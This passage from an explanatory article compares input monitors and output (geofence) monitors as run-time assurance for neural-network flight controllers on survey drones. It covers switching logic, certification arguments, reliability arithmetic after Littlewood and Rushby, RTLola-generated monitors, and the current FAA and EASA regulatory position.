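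The backup can also start from the network's last command and change it at a limited rate. This fits ASTM's rule that exactly one function supplies the output at all times, while it is not clear that a gradual mix of both functions' commands would. But a smoother switch requires more room. If the survey aircraft rolls at 15 degrees per second instead of 30, it reaches full bank a second later, and the threshold has to be up to 25 metres further from the fence.

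### Repeated switching and the return of control

Using the same threshold to switch to the backup and to return from it can cause chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between controllers. If the survey aircraft switches to the backup 200 metres from the fence and switches back at the same distance, a monitor that checks ten times a second could change controllers ten times a second. Nagarajan and colleagues list stable switching as a concern alongside chattering. Two controllers that each fly the aircraft steadily can still make it oscillate if the system alternates between them at the wrong moments.

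The usual remedy is to make the condition for return stricter than the condition for switching. If the network regains control only at 300 metres, it needs at least four seconds to fly back to the 200-metre line, so the system cannot switch again sooner than that. The drawback is that the backup keeps control for longer after each recovery.

*SOTER* builds a similar gap into its design. Each module has a safe set and a second set, φ_safer. *SOTER on ROS* describes the switch back to the primary controller as a principled way to limit the loss of performance, and adds that Phan and colleagues later proposed an alternative. For the primary controller to stay in control, the vehicle has to be far enough inside the safe set that no command from that controller could take it out within 2Δ. Otherwise, the next check might return control to the backup.

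The decision to return control depends on the learned function's behaviour as well as the aircraft's position. ASTM allows the monitor to return control once it determines that this behaviour has become acceptable. While the backup is flying, the survey aircraft's monitor can keep checking the network's proposed commands and leave the backup in control as long as those commands would steer the aircraft toward the fence. ASTM advises designers to build a backup that brings the aircraft back inside the threshold, but accepts that restarting the learned function may be impossible or undesirable. For example, if the network has a permanent defect, each return of control to it leads to another recovery, so the designer might latch the system to the backup after the third recovery.

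After an input monitor raises an alarm, the system needs its own condition for returning control to the network. Cai and Koutsoukos note that designers typically reset the running sum to zero after an alarm. If the system treated that zero as a sign that conditions were safe, the network would regain control in the same haze that had triggered the alarm, and would fly for another second or more before the sum reached its threshold again. This cycle would repeat until the haze cleared.

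A separate running sum could track evidence that the images are familiar again. The delay formula applies here too, so the sum takes longer to signal a return if the designer wants mistaken returns to be rare. The survey aircraft can wait a long time, because its backup can keep it circling well away from the fence for as long as the battery lasts.

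## Which monitor gives the stronger certification argument

A certification authority has to decide whether to approve an aircraft before most of its flights take place, so the designer has to persuade it with an argument. The designer divides a claim about the aircraft into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If any of the smaller claims is false, the argument fails. Either an input monitor or an output monitor can support the claim that the survey aircraft stays inside its fence, but the smaller claims are different for each.

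### The output argument

With a fence monitor, the designer has to support five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The bounds are correct, so the aircraft harms nobody while it stays inside them | Site survey, safety assessment | A map error or a new building |
| The monitor measures the aircraft's state independently of the network (weakest link) | Receiver accuracy, analysis of shared parts | A sensor or estimate that both of them use |
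| The monitor orders the switch whenever the aircraft crosses the threshold | Software reviews, tests and proofs | A coding error |
| The backup keeps the aircraft within the bounds from every state in which the monitor may order the switch | Calculated safe set, flight tests | More wind than the designer assumed |
| The switch takes effect in time | Worst-case timing analysis | An overloaded processor |

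The claims concern maps, sensors, ordinary software and flight mechanics, not how well the network flies, so the argument still holds after the network is retrained. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification as a benefit of run-time assurance.

The claim that the monitor has an independent measurement is the weakest of the five, because an error that the monitor shares with the network can make the monitor fail even if the other four claims are true. For a steering network on an aircraft with an assured position, the designer can usually support this claim. The claim about the backup is then the hardest to support, since it covers every trigger state and every wind. For a network that reads runway signs, there may be no independent measurement.

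### The input argument

A certification argument based on monitoring inputs must show that the detector flags every input on which the network may be unsafe. This is logically the same as showing that the network is safe on every input the detector doesn't flag. Either way, the designer has to know which inputs make the network unsafe.

A novelty detector appears to avoid this problem by flagging unfamiliar inputs instead of unsafe ones, but the designer then has to support several separate claims.

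| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags every input unlike the training data | Experiments with fog, glare and other chosen conditions | A condition that nobody thought to test |
| The network is safe on every input that the detector accepts (weakest link) | Assurance of the network itself | Errors on familiar inputs |
| When the alarm comes, the backup can still keep the aircraft within the bounds | Safe set, plus evidence of where the network has flown | A network that has already flown too close to the fence |
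| The switch takes effect in time | Timing analysis that includes the frames the detector needs | Thin haze that takes many frames to detect |

The designer also needs correct bounds and correct code, as in the output argument.

To claim that the network is safe on familiar inputs, the designer needs evidence about the learned function itself, which run-time assurance was supposed to make unnecessary. Testing can supply only part of that evidence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to support failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand by testing, provided that the tests match real operation. Supporting 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A camera that takes 20 frames a second produces 72,000 images an hour, so an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per image would still allow about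 seven errors an hour. Most of them might be harmless, but the designer would have to show that too.

The claim about the backup is also harder to support than in the output argument. A fence monitor triggers the switch while the aircraft still has room to turn, whereas a novelty detector may raise its alarm anywhere. Suppose the network flies over familiar fields to within 60 metres of the fence, and then haze sets off the detector. The alarm is correct but too late, because the backup needs 110 metres. To rule this out, the designer has to prove that the network keeps the aircraft far enough from the fence on familiar inputs, or add a fence monitor.

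If the designer follows Brat and Pai's advice and assures the network as well, much of the evidence for the weakest part of the input-monitoring argument will already exist. That evidence must still be strong enough to support the argument on its own, whereas in the output-monitoring argument it adds a second layer of defence.

### Where engineers can assure detection before flight

F3269's coverage rule is a stricter test of the two arguments. It counts only the operating points where the designer can assure detection before flight. ASTM calls something "assured" when sufficient evidence shows that it has met an acceptable level of rigor. How much evidence is sufficient depends on the safety assessment, so the rule does not always require a mathematical proof.

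For an envelope such as the fence, the designer can map the covered region, which contains every point where the receiver is accurate enough and the monitor has time to act. The region may have gaps, such as heights below 40 metres where trees block the satellite signal, but the designer knows where they are before takeoff.

A formally verified input region can also pass the test. In the hybrid version of ACAS Xu, the network provably agrees with the accepted tables in every verified box of inputs, and the check module selects the tables in the others. The designer can therefore claim every box the analysis has covered, as long as the sensors are accurate enough to identify the right one. Near the edge of a failed box, a small measurement error could give control to the network, so a cautious designer could treat the neighbouring boxes as failed too.

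The check module would still not satisfy F3269 by itself, because requirement SM-003 calls for a monitor on outputs or behaviour. But its evidence is strong, even though it examines inputs, because engineers worked out in advance what the network does with them.

Nobody has done that for a learned novelty detector on camera images. An operating point also doesn't determine what the camera records. At the same position and height, the survey aircraft may photograph bare soil in March, ripe wheat in July and glare from a flooded field in November. To count that point as covered, the designer would have to show that the detector raises an alarm for every image possible there that would make the network steer toward the fence. On a strict reading of the rule, a novelty detector therefore covers no points.

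An authority might be more lenient with a low-risk drone. Chakraborty and colleagues set a target of detecting 99.5% of failure images, which an authority could judge against an agreed level of rigor. Because that figure holds only for images like those used in calibration, the approval would have to limit the aircraft to tested places and conditions.

### Monitors generated from a specification

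An output monitor still needs correct software. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues at DLR and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security worked with Volocopter to find out how a monitor could meet DO-178C, the usual standard. Their paper, *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, compares monitors written in the specification language RTLola with the standard's objectives.

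In RTLola, engineers describe a rule as equations over streams of incoming data, and a compiler turns the equations into code. One rule in the paper requires an aircraft to validate the broadcast positions of other traffic at least every ten seconds. The RTLola version counts the position messages that arrive in each ten-second window and raises an alarm if there are none. Before generating code, the compiler checks the equations for circular dependencies, calculates how much memory they need, and works out their evaluation order.

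An RTLola monitor gives auditors the traceability that a neural network lacks. Each rule in ordinary language is a high-level requirement, and its RTLola equation is the low-level requirement. The compiler copies each rule's identifier into the code it generates, so an auditor can trace a line of code back to its rule.

Torens and colleagues give a reason why the monitor could meet each of 16 DO-178C objectives. For example, the equations are unambiguous because the language has a precise mathematical meaning. They do not ask for special credit for using a compiler to write the code, so engineers would still review and test the code in the usual way. They leave two tasks for later: qualifying the compiler as a trusted tool and certifying the logic that decides which function takes control. The work is an analysis on paper, and no authority has certified a monitor as part of it.

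The paper's example shows why the reviews matter. Another rule limits the bearing error to 0.8 degrees for traffic more than 14 nautical miles away. The printed equation marks this requirement as met when the error is greater than 0.8 degrees. Because the alarm sounds when the requirement is not met, the monitor would accept bad data and raise an alarm about good data. This may be only a slip in preparing the paper, but the equation is valid RTLola, so the compiler cannot catch the mistake and someone has to compare the equation with the original sentence.

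The printed excerpt of the generated code is also missing a bracket in the bearing formula, so it calculates something different from the equation. Engineers can catch this kind of error automatically. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, describes a compiler that annotates the code so that a verification tool can prove the code matches the specification.

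The traffic monitor is also not an output monitor. It compares incoming broadcasts with the aircraft's own surveillance sensor before the avoidance function's advice reaches the pilot, so it checks inputs. The same process would suit a rule about behaviour. Schirmer and colleagues give one from a NASA test aircraft, which must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command:

always (command = takeoff → within 40 s, altitude ≥ 600 ft)

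Conventional software assurance works for any monitor with a rule that engineers can write down exactly. Range checks on inputs and most limits on an aircraft's path meet that condition. A novelty detector does not, because its high-level requirement would be something like "flag unfamiliar images", and no one can show that an equation is equivalent to that requirement.

### When an authority may multiply two probabilities

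Suppose a network behaves unsafely once in 1,000 flight hours and its monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty. A designer would like to multiply these figures and claim one undetected failure in a million hours. Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, and Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, worked out when this multiplication is valid.

Their question came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to have a probability of failure no worse than 10⁻³ per demand. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. A regulator would not accept the absence of faults as certain, but might accept it as very likely. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system a "possibly perfect" channel, where "perfect"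 means that it will never fail.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

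The multiplication is valid because the simple channel's perfection, meaning its freedom from faults, does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that this channel contains a fault does not help predict whether the complex channel will fail on a given demand.

The result for an aircraft function with a monitor is similar:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

Here F_A is the rate at which the monitored function fails, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the function and monitor share, such as a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby regard a P_B of 10⁻³ as a modest claim for a simple monitor. The evidence for it would be a formal specification, a proof that the code satisfies it, and tests without a failure. If F_A is 10⁻³ per hour, the product of F_A and P_B is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

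The shared term M can easily be larger than that. On the survey aircraft, the network and the fence monitor both use the satellite receiver. If the receiver gave a seriously wrong position undetected once in 100,000 hours, M would be 10⁻⁵, ten times the product. A better proof of the monitor's code would then hardly improve the total, but a second receiver of a different type might. If the monitor used a position estimated by the network, all the network's dangerous position errors would count toward M, and the monitor would receive almost no credit.

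Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so an authority also has to ask how confident the designer is in them. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo. Suppose a designer is 95% sure that the complex channel's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that the simple channel's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. The designer can then be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This is a strong claim, but a 15% doubt is a lot for an authority to accept.

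Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that assessors had no experience of assigning a probability of imperfection. Their formula identifies the numbers that need justifying, but an authority would still need a reason to believe that this probability is 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻².

### Why a measured miss rate earns less credit

A novelty detector that misses 5 of 100 dangerous images in a test is imperfect, so its P_B is 1. The bound then becomes M + F_A, which is no better than the bound without a monitor. The detector may still be useful, but the designer needs a different argument to justify multiplying the network's failure rate by 5%.

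That reason would have to be independence. When two channels can both fail, Littlewood and Rushby give the probability that they fail together as

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure in each kind of situation. The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other.

The next table shows how much this can matter, with invented numbers for the survey aircraft.

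| | Share of situations | Network would act unsafely | Detector would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Low sun | 10% | 5% | 41% |
| Average | | 0.59% | 5% |

Multiplying the network's average failure rate by the detector's average miss rate gives about 3 undetected failures in 10,000 situations. The correct figure is about 21, because 85% of the network's failures happen in low sun, where the detector performs worst. The detector misses about 35% of the network's failures, although its average miss rate is 5%.

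The covariance can also be negative. If the network fails mainly in thick fog, and the detector recognises fog best, the designer may deserve more credit than the average suggests. To find out, engineers have to test the detector on the network's own failures, in the proportions that occur in service. Those proportions are unknown for conditions that nobody has tested.

An output monitor has a similar weakness, because possible perfection covers only how well the monitor carries out its rule, not whether the rule matches the real danger, which Littlewood and Rushby call fidelity. They illustrate it with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The roll rates were real, but the monitor worked exactly as specified,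 and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

Fidelity varies from one situation to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby count it towards reliability but not perfection. The two kinds of monitor differ most in fidelity. A fence monitor watches distance to the fence, and crossing the fence is the event the designer wants to prevent, so the rule can mismatch the danger only through errors in the measurement or the predicted turn. An input monitor checks whether the input is familiar, which corresponds much less closely to danger. The output argument is therefore clearly stronger for a learned controller with an independently measured position. For a perception function without a second source, the input argument may be the only one available, but it is still weak.

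### How false switches add to the risk

Flight 903 also shows that a false alarm can endanger an aircraft. A designer can compare this danger with that of missed detections in a simple sum:

risk per hour = (rate of unsafe behaviour × probability of a miss) + (rate of false switches × probability that the backup does harm)

Suppose the network behaves unsafely 10⁻³ times per hour and the monitor misses 5% of these events. The monitor also makes 0.1 false switches per hour, and the backup does harm in one of every 10,000 false switches. Missed events add 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour to the risk and false switches add 1 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one harmful event in 17,000 hours. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

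| Case | Risk from misses | Risk from false switches | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor misses 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One false switch per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Backup does harm in 1% of false switches | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| No monitor | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 1 × 10⁻³ |

With the starting values, false switches become the larger risk once there is more than one every two hours. A detector that cuts misses by a factor of 50 reduces the total risk by a factor of only 5.5, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from false switches. If the backup does harm in 1% of false switches, as it could if it landed straight ahead over a populated area, the aircraft is slightly safer without a monitor.

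The sum leaves out the chance that the backup fails in a real emergency. Recovering from a steep turn near the fence is harder than taking over in level flight. If the backup failed in 1% of real emergencies, those failures would add about 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour to the sum, as much as the false switches add in the starting case.

Littlewood and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from their own formula. They suggest that if a false alarm has serious consequences, the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. A higher probability would be acceptable if tests showed that false alarms are rare, or if the response to an alarm were milder, such as slowing the aircraft down.

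### From one in a billion to the farm drone

The target for large passenger aircraft is far stricter than any of these totals. Littlewood and Rushby show how the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour can be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of failure to prevent over the life of the fleet, so each kind can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

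If every event in the sum would be a catastrophe, the starting risk of 6 × 10⁻⁵ is 60,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹. To meet the target with the same network and backup, and with the allowance split equally between the two terms, the monitor could miss only one unsafe event in two million and make only one false switch in 200,000 hours. Showing that miss rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about six million dangerous situations without a miss. A designer could not do this for a novelty detector. For an output monitor, a proof can replace most of the testing, but the shared sensors would also have to meet the target.

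Small uncrewed aircraft have different targets because the authority considers where they fly. Schirmer and colleagues describe a camera drone that crashes every thousand hours. The aircraft is unsafe by normal standards, but the operation may be safe if the drone flies only over unpopulated land. European rules for the "specific" category of drone operations follow this principle. The operator assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and this assessment gives the operation a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI.

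According to Torens and colleagues, EASA has proposed that at SAIL IV, functions whose failure would directly cause loss of control should meet design assurance level C. Operations riskier than SAIL VI need a fully certified aircraft. Air taxis that carry passengers over cities must meet the one-in-a-billion target. A fence monitor that is adequate on a farm drone could therefore fall far short of what an air taxi needs.

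### What the FAA and EASA have accepted

A standard becomes a recognised way to satisfy a US aviation rule when the FAA formally accepts it as a means of compliance. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, for example, the FAA accepted an ASTM standard on how drones broadcast their identity, with some additions of its own. The FAA does not appear to have published a similar notice for F3269 for any class of aircraft.

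In the 2017 edition of F3269, ASTM envisioned that applicants would use the practice as a means of compliance for routine operations. The 2021 edition notes that there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions. A designer can still base an argument on F3269, but has to persuade the FAA of its merits in each project.

The FAA has accepted other ASTM standards more recently. AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reports that four of them, covering light-sport airplanes, gliders, powered-lift aircraft and gyroplanes, took effect as means of compliance in July 2026. The agency had not accepted any standard for light-sport aircraft with simplified flight controls.

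Part 108 is the main rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published a proposal in August 2025, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the legal deadline for the final version, which has been under government review since July. Until the rule takes effect, a designer can apply for a waiver. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) explains that applicants must show that their operation would not adversely affect safety, or would be as safe as one that follows the rule they want waived. New technology without precedent is one ground for eligibility. An applicant could use the output argument in such a safety case, even though the FAA has not endorsed F3269.

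The monitor's own software may also be easier to assure on small drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), updated in August, is meant for cases where conventional standards may require more than the risk justifies. It could reduce the cost of assuring a fence monitor for the survey aircraft if the authority agreed to its use.

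EASA gives input monitoring a larger role than F3269 does. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA asks for checks on both inputs and outputs, and Schirmer and colleagues add that applicants can meet several of the guidance's objectives by monitoring input data. So in Europe, a designer who offers only a fence monitor may have to explain why the network's inputs go unchecked, even if the output argument is complete.

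This guidance is not yet law. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also issued a new version of its concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

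The first approvals may go to individual projects before the rules are finished. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic-detection system early in 2026. The system's safety would still be assessed in service. CAPA does not report whether the approval followed or whether the design included run-time assurance. None of the FAA and EASA decisions described here approves a learned function on the basis of its monitor.
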